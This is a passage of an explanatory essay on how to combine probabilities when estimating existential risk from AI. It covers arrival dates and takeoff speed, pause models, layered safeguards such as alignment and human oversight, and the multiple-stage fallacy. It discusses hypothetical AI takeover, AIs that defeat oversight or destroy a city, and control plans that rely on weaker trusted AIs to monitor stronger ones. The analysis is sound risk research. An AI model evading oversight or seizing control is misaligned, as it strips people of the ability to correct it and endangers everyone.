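Froolow replied that the average matters less than the difference between low-risk and high-risk worlds, which call for different actions. Any single number hides that difference. Suppose you buy a house in an area where houses have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, and then learn that houses wired by a certain bad electrician have a 50% chance while the rest have about 1%. Expensive insurance might have been sensible for a 10% risk, but now it makes more sense to find out who wired your house,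 and then either replace the wiring or stop worrying. Froolow argues that funders should similarly spend more on finding out which kind of world we are in.

That is good advice if the survey shows a mixture of safe and dangerous worlds, but it may only show a mixture of people with different views. Imagine one respondent who thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, and another who thinks alignment is equally likely to be so easy that we have a 99% chance of surviving or so hard that we have a 1% chance. Both would answer 50% on the survey, but research into which world we are in could be very valuable to the second and useless to the first.

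## Letting the risk of catastrophe vary with the arrival date

teradimich's last two factors, 0.9 × 0.9, give ASI the same 81% chance of killing everyone whether it arrives in 2027 or 2034. But seven more years of alignment research could make a difference, and AI might also be improving at a different speed by then. To allow for this, a forecaster can divide the future into periods and give each one its own risk:

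P(catastrophe) = the sum, over all periods, of P(ASI arrives in the period) × P(catastrophe | ASI arrives in the period).

This is the law of total probability with one term per period. The periods must not overlap, and together they must cover every date at which ASI might arrive. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| ASI arrives | Probability | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
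| By 2030 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 2031–2045 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| After 2045 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.23 |

(For simplicity, ASI always arrives eventually. Futures in which it never does would add nothing to the total.)

The average risk given ASI, 0.23, works for all dates together but can misstate the risk for a single period. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.23 gives a 0.07 probability of catastrophe from ASI that arrives by 2030, when the correct figure is 0.12. For ASI that arrives after 2045, the same calculation also gives 0.07, more than twice the correct 0.03.

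The average also depends on the timeline used to calculate it, so it can't be combined with someone else's timeline. In October 2025, Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022) showed a risk of 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040–2059 and 15% for 2060–2099. Someone who accepts these four risks and gives the periods probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% gets a total risk of 37%. Someone else who accepts the same risks but gives the periods probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% gets 21%. The totals differ only because the two people disagree about when AGI will arrive, though the totals alone could suggest that they disagree about how dangerous it is.

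The Metaculus figures themselves are weak evidence. The page showed the same 50% for 2022–2024, a period that had already ended, and forecasters get no credit on the site for correctly predicting human extinction.

For the four-number estimate, we can use the two-year steps from the calculation of which event comes first. ASI came first with a probability of 0.40 by the end of 2030 and 0.28 from 2031 to 2034. Suppose that the chance of alignment remaining unsolved is 0.9 in the first of these periods and 0.7 in the second. Then the risk is

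0.40 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50,

compared with 0.55 if both periods have the same 0.9.

The sum can also include the ten years that Jurkovic's claim covers but teradimich's deadline excludes. In this calculation, 0.32 of futures have no ASI before 2035. If ASI arrives by 2045 in half of those, with a 0.5 chance that alignment is unsolved by then, they add 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.07. The total is 0.57, so the longer period more than offsets the lower risk.

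### When a disruption delays ASI

In the three-period example, suppose that a disruption moves 0.1 of probability from the first period to the last. The three probabilities become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the total risk is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.20.

This is 0.03 lower than before. The calculation assumes that the disruption does not change the risk in each period, so that a future in which a war delayed ASI until 2050 is as safe as one in which ASI would have arrived then anyway.

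A war could easily leave the world less safe than that, for example by making the US and China less willing to slow down. If this raises the risk from ASI after 2045 from 0.1 to 0.2, the total risk is 0.24, slightly higher than without the war. The totals with and without the war are equal when the late risk is 0.175. A modest increase is enough to raise the total because it applies to every future with late ASI, including those that the war didn't delay. If it applied only to the delayed futures, the war would raise the total only if their risk ended up above 0.4, the level it would have been without the war.

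### Early ASI and fast takeoff

Early ASI may be more dangerous partly because it would probably follow a faster takeoff, meaning a shorter time between AI that can do AI research and ASI. That would leave people less time to notice and fix problems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats fast takeoffs as riskier for a similar reason.

Short timelines and fast takeoffs can have a common cause. If improvements in AI are easy to find, ASI comes sooner and the last steps also go faster. An older forecast, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, assumes that training AGI would take about 10³⁶ computing operations with the algorithms of 2020. It gives a chance of about 25% that takeoff lasts less than a year. With a requirement 100,000 times smaller, which would also bring AGI closer, the chance is about 40%. (Takeoff here runs from AI that could do 20% of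 the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it.)

The AI Futures Model gives a more direct measure of the link. Once AI has fully automated AI research, better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In the older model behind the scenario AI 2027, each doubling of this speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. In the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, with Eli Lifland's parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. This assumes that progress comes only from better "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

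In 17% of all simulations, self-improvement was at least as fast as the AI 2027 model assumed. The share was 35% among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, meaning an AI that matches a leading company's best programmers but works much faster and in many copies. So simulations with such fast self-improvement were about twice as likely as the average simulation to reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

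Part of this correlation follows from the model's structure, because some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder. The modelers deliberately added the rest by specifying that when AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste tends to as well. That is a reasonable guess, since the same training methods might improve both, but it means the 35% partly reflects the modelers' opinion and isn't independent evidence for it.

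Daniel Kokotajlo wasn't sure that the correlation was right. If AGI takes a long time to arrive, companies will have vast amounts of computing power by then. Kokotajlo also expects the first methods that work to use computing power inefficiently, which would leave much room for quick improvement. A late takeoff could therefore be extremely fast.

Even if the correlation is real, it has a limited effect on the risk. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 0.6 after self-improvement as fast as in the AI 2027 model and 0.2 otherwise. The average risk is then 0.27 over all simulations and 0.34 over those with a superhuman coder in 2027. Whatever the two risks are, these averages can differ by at most 18 percentage points, because self-improvement is that fast in 17% of all simulations and 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027. In the three-period example, the risk from ASI by 2030 is 17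 points above the average. Fast self-improvement could explain that difference by itself only if it almost always led to catastrophe and slower self-improvement almost never did.

The AI Futures Project changed the model in August 2026 to reflect that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised two estimates about research taste, which makes such takeoffs more likely. The update doesn't include new versions of the 17% and 35% figures. METR's simpler model can't be used to check those figures either, because Kwa uses it only to predict timelines.

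The August forecasts include a good example of changing a timeline while preserving the correlation. To make the model's dates for the Automated Coder more cautious, Brendan Halstead reweighted each simulation and adjusted some very short and very long takeoffs. Simulations with early dates still tended to have fast takeoffs. If Halstead had drawn dates and takeoff lengths from separate distributions, the correlation would have disappeared, as it did when Froolow mixed the answers of different survey respondents.

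Late ASI would tend to follow slow takeoffs even if takeoff speed were independent of when takeoff starts, because a slow takeoff delays ASI. Suppose AI fully automates coding in either 2028 or 2033, and ASI follows either one or seven years later, with all four combinations equally likely. ASI then arrives in 2029, 2034, 2035 or 2040. The two earlier dates come from fast takeoffs and the two later ones from slow takeoffs.

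This effect could be large because forecasts of takeoff length are widely spread. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview recorded before the August update, Lifland gave a median of two years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, but thought there was about a 20% chance of it taking more than ten. Lifland remarked that slow takeoffs feel less pressing because people can act on them later. Having that extra time to act is also a reason to assign slow takeoffs a lower risk.

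### Other ways in which time changes the risk

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research group Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that a longer timeline probably means a lower risk of AI takeover.

Takeoff speed is one of Forethought's reasons. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI rely on weaker AIs that people already trust to monitor it, help train it and protect important computer systems from it. If capabilities jump too quickly, the trusted AIs will be too weak to do this. Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower, partly because they are more likely to depend on making more chips, which takes longer than improving software.

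Longer timelines also give people more time to prepare. Compared with 2027, the world would have had eight more years of progress in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity by 2035, and 18 more by 2045, perhaps with help from AI. More people would be working on safety, too. The effective altruism community, for example, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. Forethought points out, though, that movements can also fizzle out or lose their values.

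The best argument that early ASI would be less risky is that current methods might be unusually safe. Today's models learn from human writing before any other training, so they start with a deep understanding of human values. An AI trained from scratch to win strategy games would probably be much harder to align. ASI in 2027 would almost certainly come from current methods, while ASI in 2045 might come from more dangerous ones. But this favors early ASI only if companies are likely to replace training on human writing with something less safe by 2045.

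A longer wait for ASI also leaves more time for other disasters. Early AI might help someone engineer a pandemic before ASI can provide better defenses, and a war between great powers may be especially likely in the years just before ASI. The sum over arrival dates omits catastrophes before ASI, so an estimate of total existential risk needs a separate term for them.

Two of the researchers behind the note, Mia and Will, estimated such risks over roughly the next century, assuming that AI doesn't take over. They also estimated the risk that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all of the world's resources. That could count as an existential catastrophe if it permanently ruined humanity's prospects. The last column combines their figures using the chain rule:

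| AI fully automates AI research by the end of | Extreme concentration of power (Mia, Will) | Other catastrophes, given no such concentration (Mia, Will) | Either (Mia, Will) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24%, 20% | 3%, 1.5% | 26%, 21% |
| 2035 | 20%, 13.5% | 4%, 3% | 23%, 16% |
| 2045 | 25%, 20% | 5%, 4.5% | 29%, 24% |

The risk of other catastrophes rises with time, but only by two or three percentage points. Concentration of power matters more, and Mia and Will both think it is least likely on the middle timeline. A fast takeoff in 2027 could let a small group in the US seize control. By 2045, China is more likely to be in the lead, and they both put the chance of extreme concentration at about 50% if China wins.

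So whether a later arrival is safer depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. In the first example, the risk of AI takeover is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on the three timelines. Adding Mia's estimates for the futures without a takeover brings the total risks to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.36. Moving the arrival date from 2035 to 2045 halves the risk of takeover but hardly changes the total.

These estimates are not robust. The researchers call many of their numbers guesses and say that on another day they might have rated the shortest timeline as the one leading to the best future if no takeover occurs.

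### Risk that builds up during takeoff

Extra time adds danger if powerful but unsafe AIs are already running, and reduces it if people use the time to make later AIs safer. Gan's model includes both effects. It covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and its hazard of losing control is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Here h is the monthly danger from running an AI at the current level of capability, v is how fast capability is rising, and k is the danger per unit of capability gained. S measures safety knowledge on a scale where adding 0.69 halves the hazard λ. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−Λ), where Λ is the sum of λ over the whole period.

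If a company halves its speed without learning more about safety, it doubles the total danger from running AIs and leaves the danger from advancing unchanged. Slowing down therefore reduces the risk only if the extra safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

Gan takes the overall risk from *How to pace the US frontier*, where the AI Futures Project gives a 75% chance of AI takeover in an 18-month takeoff at full speed. The group thinks the risk might fall to around 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. It offers both numbers only as examples and says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan treats the safer regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard to bring the risk down to 40%.

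The calculation works as follows:

- A 75% risk corresponds to a total hazard of −ln 0.25 = 1.386.
- Twelve months of safety research reduce this to 36% of its original value, or 0.493.
- Waiting adds 0.018, since the AI at the start isn't very dangerous.
- The new total is 0.511, and 1 − e^(−0.511) = 0.40.

Because Gan chose the productivity of research to match the 40%, the result isn't evidence that a pause would work. If research achieved nothing and computing power didn't grow, the pause would only add 12 months of exposure to the risk. In a different scenario, strict limits on the computing power available for improving AI lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 30, and raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research is useless.

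The timing of a pause matters too. In Gan's main scenario, a month of waiting at the start lowers the total hazard by 0.117, but waiting after about month 16 raises it, because the current AI is already dangerous and little of the takeoff is left to make safer. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when smarter AIs can help with safety research. Gan finds some support for this. If research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start a 12-month pause is around month nine. Even then, the risk is only slightly higher if the pause starts immediately (30%) than if it starts at the best date (27%).

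In the model, a pause can also reduce risk even if researchers learn nothing from it. Computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so the company then moves faster through the levels at which running an AI is most dangerous. This effect alone means that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The result assumes that the danger from advancing is proportional to speed. If rapid jumps are more dangerous than that, the faster advance after a pause could cancel the benefit.

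### Early ASI and making ASI earlier

The three-period table gives the risk in futures where ASI happens to arrive early or late, and those futures may differ in other ways. It therefore does not show that a policy which delays ASI from 2030 to 2050 would cut the risk from 0.4 to 0.1.

Suppose that AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve, and that its danger depends only on this:

| | Easy to improve | Hard to improve |
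|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that ASI arrives early | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Risk of catastrophe, whenever ASI arrives | 0.5 | 0.1 |

ASI arrives early in 0.40 of futures, and most of those are futures in which AI is easy to improve. The risk given early ASI is

(0.35 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1) / 0.40 = 0.45.

The same calculation gives a risk of 0.20 for late ASI, and the overall risk is 0.30. Delaying every early ASI would leave the overall risk at 0.30 rather than lower it to 0.20, because the arrival date doesn't affect the risk in either kind of world.

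The mistake comes from using the wrong weights. When ASI happens to arrive late, the chance that AI is easy to improve falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the risk is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.20. A policy that forces ASI to arrive late doesn't change how easy AI is to improve. To find the risk under that policy, one has to keep the original weights:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

This also applies to the disruption that moved 0.1 of probability from the first period to the last. It lowered the total risk by 0.03 because the delayed futures were given the last period's lower risk. If those futures were dangerous because AI was easy to improve, their risk would stay at 0.4 and the total would stay at 0.23.

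The error can also make a useful delay look harmful. If governments slow AI down mainly when it seems especially dangerous, many futures with late ASI will have started out with a high risk. Catastrophe could then be more common in futures with late ASI than in those with early ASI, even if the delay made each delayed future safer than it would otherwise have been.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a delay of this kind, in which the US and Chinese governments put off superintelligence (ASI) from 2030 to 2040. ASI could also arrive in 2040 because it was hard to build, or because a war destroyed the chip factories. Suppose that, if ASI arrives in 2040, these three explanations have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the corresponding risks of catastrophe are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4. A forecaster should then give ASI in 2040 a risk of 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.15. A government deciding whether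 to agree to a delay should compare the 0.05 with the risk it would face if it refused, which the forecast doesn't include.

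## Combining several safeguards or several dangers

Positive dependence raises the chance that every stage of a catastrophe happens. It has the opposite effect on a list of dangers when any one of them would be enough. Take two events with a probability of 10% each:

| How the two events are related | Both happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 10% | 10% |
| They are independent | 1% | 19% |
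| They exclude each other | 0% | 20% |

Each row adds up to 20%, because

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Dependence raises one column by as much as it lowers the other. If the events are failures of two safeguards, and catastrophe requires both to fail, the middle column gives the risk, which is highest when the failures always coincide. If the events are two dangers, either of which would be fatal, the last column gives the risk, which is lowest when the dangers always coincide. Dependence matters much more for the safeguards, where it can make the risk ten times as high as it would be under independence. For the two dangers, the highest risk is only twice the lowest.

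### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the risk from AI with a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes in it. Humanity survives if any one of four layers works:

- technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful
- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful
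- alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity
- oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has such goals

The ban is one of the disruptions in teradimich's estimate. It might also follow from another disruption, since Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident could lead governments to act, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But they want a ban that lasts for thousands of years, so a two-year moratorium wouldn't be enough, and they admit that no accident has ever held back a technology for that long.

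To get the probability that AI destroys humanity (which for them includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy), they apply the chain rule to the failures. They work through several imaginary forecasters, whose chances of success for each layer all assume that the earlier layers have failed:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | AI destroys humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
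| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable and that the risk is at least about 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance to at least one of the two plateaus happening still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the risk below 5%, that person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work.

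The arithmetic has two small errors, neither of which affects this argument. If each layer has a 5–25% chance of working, the risk is 32–81%, not 24–81%. The factor of 6,561 between the pessimist and the strong optimist applies to their estimates of the chance of destruction, not the chance of survival, for which the factor is only about three.

### Layers that fail together

Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers to two boat companies, either of which could rescue a castaway. If bad weather is the usual reason boats stay in port, the second company is less likely to send a boat when the first one doesn't.

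Likewise, the four layers can fail together. When each fails half the time, the chance that all four fail is 6.25% if they are independent, but 33% with the hidden factor used earlier, which sets each layer's probability of failure to either 90% or 10%. With that factor, the layers' chances of working, each given that the earlier ones have failed, are 50%, 18%, 11% and 10%. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is a valid result, but it requires believing that oversight would still have an even chance of working after science, politics and alignment had all failed, not just that each layer has an even chance overall.

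It is partly disputed whether the real layers share such a factor. Cappelen and colleagues argue in their introduction that the challenges to each layer are structurally independent of the others. Later they accept that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, because AIs in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to control. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that they haven't shown that powerful AIs will engage in destructive conflict with us. Anyone persuaded by this should raise their estimate of the chance that each of these two layers works, so the likelihood of conflict acts as a hidden factor shared by both.

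Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that safeguards that look separate may rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. Finding out what the safeguards depend on is therefore more informative than counting them.

Some layers may instead be more likely to work when another fails. In one scenario Cappelen and colleagues describe, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose governments would impose a ban in 60% of futures where the city is destroyed and only 20% of those where it is saved. Then saving the city doubles the chance that development continues, from 40% to 80%.

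This kind of dependence lowers the chance that every layer fails. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety advocates should prepare to use any accident that occurs to win support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing a particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban, and accidents do harm of their own.

### Ways of surviving that nobody listed

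The product of the four failure probabilities equals the risk only if the four layers cover every way of surviving. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, doubts that they do. There might be many superhuman AIs, some hostile to human goals, that stop one another from taking over. Humans wouldn't be overseeing anything in this scenario, so it doesn't fit the fourth layer well. An estimator who overlooks it will underestimate humanity's chance of survival.

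Dung therefore treats the product as an upper bound. Adding a fifth layer called "anything else" wouldn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't imagined. The more traditional method of listing the ways AI could destroy humanity misses some of the dangers, so it gives a lower bound. Dung recommends using both methods. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

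In responses published in December 2025, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to add a world of many competing AIs as a fifth layer. But they doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. They compare the method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The list may be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on it.

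They are probably right about the size of this error. If the missing layer has a 20% chance of working after the other four have failed, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25% to 5%. To halve the risk, the missing layer would need a 50% chance of working in those same cases.

### When one danger is enough

Oversight has to keep working for as long as dangerous AIs exist. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even small risks of failure will build up over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. For example, an independent risk of 0.1% a year gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 years. If there is instead a 50% chance that the annual risk is 0.2% and a 50% chance that it is zero, the chance of at least one failure falls to 43%, although the average annual risk is the same. Uncertainty about a shared factor therefore makes it less likely that a repeated danger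 ever strikes, even though it makes it more likely that all four layers fail.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord considers the combined existential risk from all sources. *Critical Review of The Precipice* reports that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, with about ten percentage points of that from unaligned AI. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord asks readers not to treat such figures as precise, because they show only the right order of magnitude.

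Whether one can add such figures depends on what they are conditional on. Humanity can go extinct only once, so extinction by AI, by a pandemic and by nuclear war are mutually exclusive, and the probabilities of all such causes add up to the total risk of extinction. If Ord's figures are read this way, his 10% for AI leaves 6.7 percentage points for everything else. But if 10% were the chance that AI destroys humanity *provided nothing else does so first*, and the dangers were independent, the other dangers would have to come to 7.4% to give the same total. That difference is far too small to matter for estimates this rough.

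Dependence has a larger effect on how much removing a danger lowers the total risk. Ord measures a danger's importance by how much it contributes to total risk. In the example of two 10% dangers, removing one lowers the total by ten percentage points if they exclude each other, by nine if they are independent, and not at all if they always coincide.

*A Critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a program for criticizing influential work, calls Ord's mathematics of combined risks very solid but says some of the results are counterintuitive. Eliminating one of two independent 90% dangers, for instance, lowers the total risk from 99% to 90%. Eliminating one of two independent 10% dangers lowers it by the same nine points, from 19% to 10%.

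*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes researchers, including Ord, for treating the dangers as nearly independent. This assumption makes little difference to the total risk when each danger has a low probability. The criticism is stronger if one danger makes another worse, because then the individual probabilities may be wrong before anyone combines them. Ord allows for this with "risk factors", which raise the chance of an existential catastrophe without directly causing one.

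Suppose that AI destroys humanity in 8% of futures without a war between great powers and in 20% of futures with one, and that the chance of such a war is 20%. The overall risk from AI is then

0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.104.

An estimator who pictures only peaceful futures will say 8%. Positive dependence between dangers lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe only if the probability of each stays the same. A newly discovered link is often a reason to raise one of those probabilities, so it would be a mistake to find such links reassuring.

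### Disruption as a route to catastrophe

A disruption can delay ASI, make it more dangerous, or be part of the catastrophe itself. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might destroy humanity's future. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

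Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots follow, and people no longer trust each other or their institutions enough to organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

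Suppose that society depends on five systems, such as electricity and finance, that each has a 10% chance of failing in a given decade, and that civilization collapses only if at least three fail. Because no single failure is enough, the mathematics is closer to that of several safeguards than to that of several dangers. The failures might be independent, or they might be linked because one possible world in five is fragile. In the linked case, each system has a 40% chance of failing in a fragile world and a 2.5% chance elsewhere, so the average is still 10%.

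| | Independent failures | Failures linked by fragility |
|---|---|---|
| At least one system fails | 41% | 28% |
| At least three fail | 0.9% | 6% |

The link makes a decade with no failures more likely and a collapse about seven times more likely. A long quiet period is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the systems failed independently.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The example supports the claim that disruption can spread quickly, but not that it could be permanent, since economies recovered.

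The four layers also offer less protection if the accumulative hypothesis is true. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a technical plateau wouldn't remove this kind of risk, because AI too weak to take over could still make society fragile. Accidents would also be less likely to lead to a ban. Before the financial crisis, for example, banks gradually cut their cash reserves, but they could borrow from one another when they ran short, so regulators had no failures to react to until the system was close to breaking.

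Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction over centuries counts as powerful, so a world with such AI hasn't reached a technical plateau. This keeps their model consistent but makes a plateau less likely, so someone who gave it a 50% chance with only an AI takeover in mind should lower that estimate. They also concede that an AI race could lead the US and China into a nuclear war before anyone builds powerful AI. Their four layers aren't meant to cover that case, so even a correct product of the four failure probabilities could understate the total existential risk connected with AI.

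Sienicki and Sienicki provide a formula that does cover it. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and let E be an existential outcome, meaning extinction, a collapse that humanity can never reverse, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E and not C).

The last term covers outcomes without any such catastrophe, for example if people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. The formula doesn't require independence. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, and they stress that severe damage isn't enough for an existential outcome. Anyone arguing from C to an existential outcome also has to explain why humanity wouldn't recover.

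The first term includes a war that AI progress provokes before any ASI exists, which teradimich's estimate leaves out. Multiplying by 0.8 for "no disruption" discards every disrupted future, as though disruption always made people safe. Adding back the disrupted futures in which ASI still arrives corrects only part of this, because it still omits a nuclear war that prevents ASI by permanently ending civilization.

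The missing piece is easy to add, since those futures don't overlap with the ones in which ASI causes the catastrophe. Suppose that one disruption in ten is a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI progress helped to cause, and that humanity never recovers from one in five of those. The extra risk is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004.

A war that would have happened without AI isn't included here, though it would belong in an estimate of existential risk from all causes.

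An extra 0.4 percentage points is negligible next to a total risk of around 50%, and even a figure several times higher would hardly affect the argument on LessWrong. It matters more to someone who thinks ASI is unlikely to arrive soon or unlikely to be dangerous. If that person puts the risk from ASI at 0.5%, including the wars it might provoke before it arrives nearly doubles the estimate.

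## Checking a long chain of conditional probabilities

The chain rule gives the right answer only if every number in it is right, and conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Small errors in the same direction compound over many stages. If each of six probabilities is 10% too low, for example, their product is 47% too low.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, describes a common mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages that must all happen before an event, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and gets a misleadingly small number.

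### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. That comes to 0.5⁶, or about 2%. Trump won the nomination, although Silver's estimate was about 5% a month after the article, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, and still only 12 or 13% in early January 2016, according to Fortune (2016).

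One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things do happen. The odds along the way are better evidence. When Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast, Trump had passed four of the six stages and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of being nominated. On Silver's numbers it should have been 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. (The comparison is slightly unfair, because traders knew how well Trump had done in the early stages, not just that he had passed them.)

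A hidden factor can explain both the low odds at the start and the high odds later. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage with a probability of 0.95, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with 0.45 at each stage. The marginal probability of every stage is then 50%, as in Silver's list. But the chance of passing all six is

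0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.45⁶ = 0.08,

four or five times Silver's figure. After four stages, the chance of passing the last two is 68%, close to what the markets said.

Silver later wrote that he had "acted like a pundit" and that his starting estimate should have been 10–12% (Wang, 2016, *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*). Six stages with a probability of 69% each multiply to about 11%. Using 69% instead of 50% at each stage makes the final answer about seven times as high, though someone jotting down rough numbers might not think much about the difference.

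### What goes wrong, and how to test for it

Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the last stages by picturing Trump as he seemed in 2015, rather than as he would seem after winning the early ones. Even people who know they should use conditional probabilities tend to update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. One test is to ask what would explain the earlier stages happening, and whether that explanation makes the next stage more likely. A forecaster who gives a late stage the same probability with or without the earlier stages should have a reason to think the stages are unrelated.

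A chain can also leave out other ways of reaching the same outcome. A forecaster can check for this by assuming, one stage at a time, that the stage fails, and then trying to describe how the outcome could still happen. Yudkowsky doesn't think this error mattered much in Silver's forecast.

People also avoid probabilities near 0 and 1. Suppose a claim has a true probability of 0.9, and someone splits it into 24 sub-claims that must all hold. Giving each one 0.95 seems confident, but 0.95²⁴ is only 0.29. To get back to 0.9, the sub-claims would need conditional probabilities of about 0.996 each, which few people would assign. A skeptic can therefore lower the estimate by adding stages, perhaps without meaning to.

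One way to check the estimate is to split or merge stages. If you divide a stage with a probability of 0.8 into two equally likely steps, each should get about 0.89. If 0.8 still feels right for both, the final answer depends on how many stages you happened to list.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried more about overconfidence from crude models than about underconfidence. But the two problems can occur together, because cautious probabilities for each stage can multiply to an extremely confident conclusion, such as a 98% chance that Trump would lose.

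### In defense of multiplying

The chain rule still holds despite this criticism, and some events do require many things to go a certain way. Joseph Carlsmith, whose six-stage argument has been criticized on these grounds, gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and shortly afterwards is struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Estimating an event's probability directly can hide how much has to happen first.

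Yudkowsky called a calculation by Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. It was about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied that all the probabilities were already conditional, though the post hadn't made this clear enough. He had left out alternative routes on purpose, because he thought one route was far more likely than any other. He also objected to the suggestion that he was a motivated skeptic. Two friends had mostly convinced him that cryonics was worthwhile, and he changed his mind only after working through the estimate.

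Another commenter suspected that Kaufman had still updated too little. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, it would probably be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make it more likely that someone develops the technology for revival. Adjusting each of roughly 30 probabilities for possibilities like this is hard, so the suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show how far off Kaufman's answer was.

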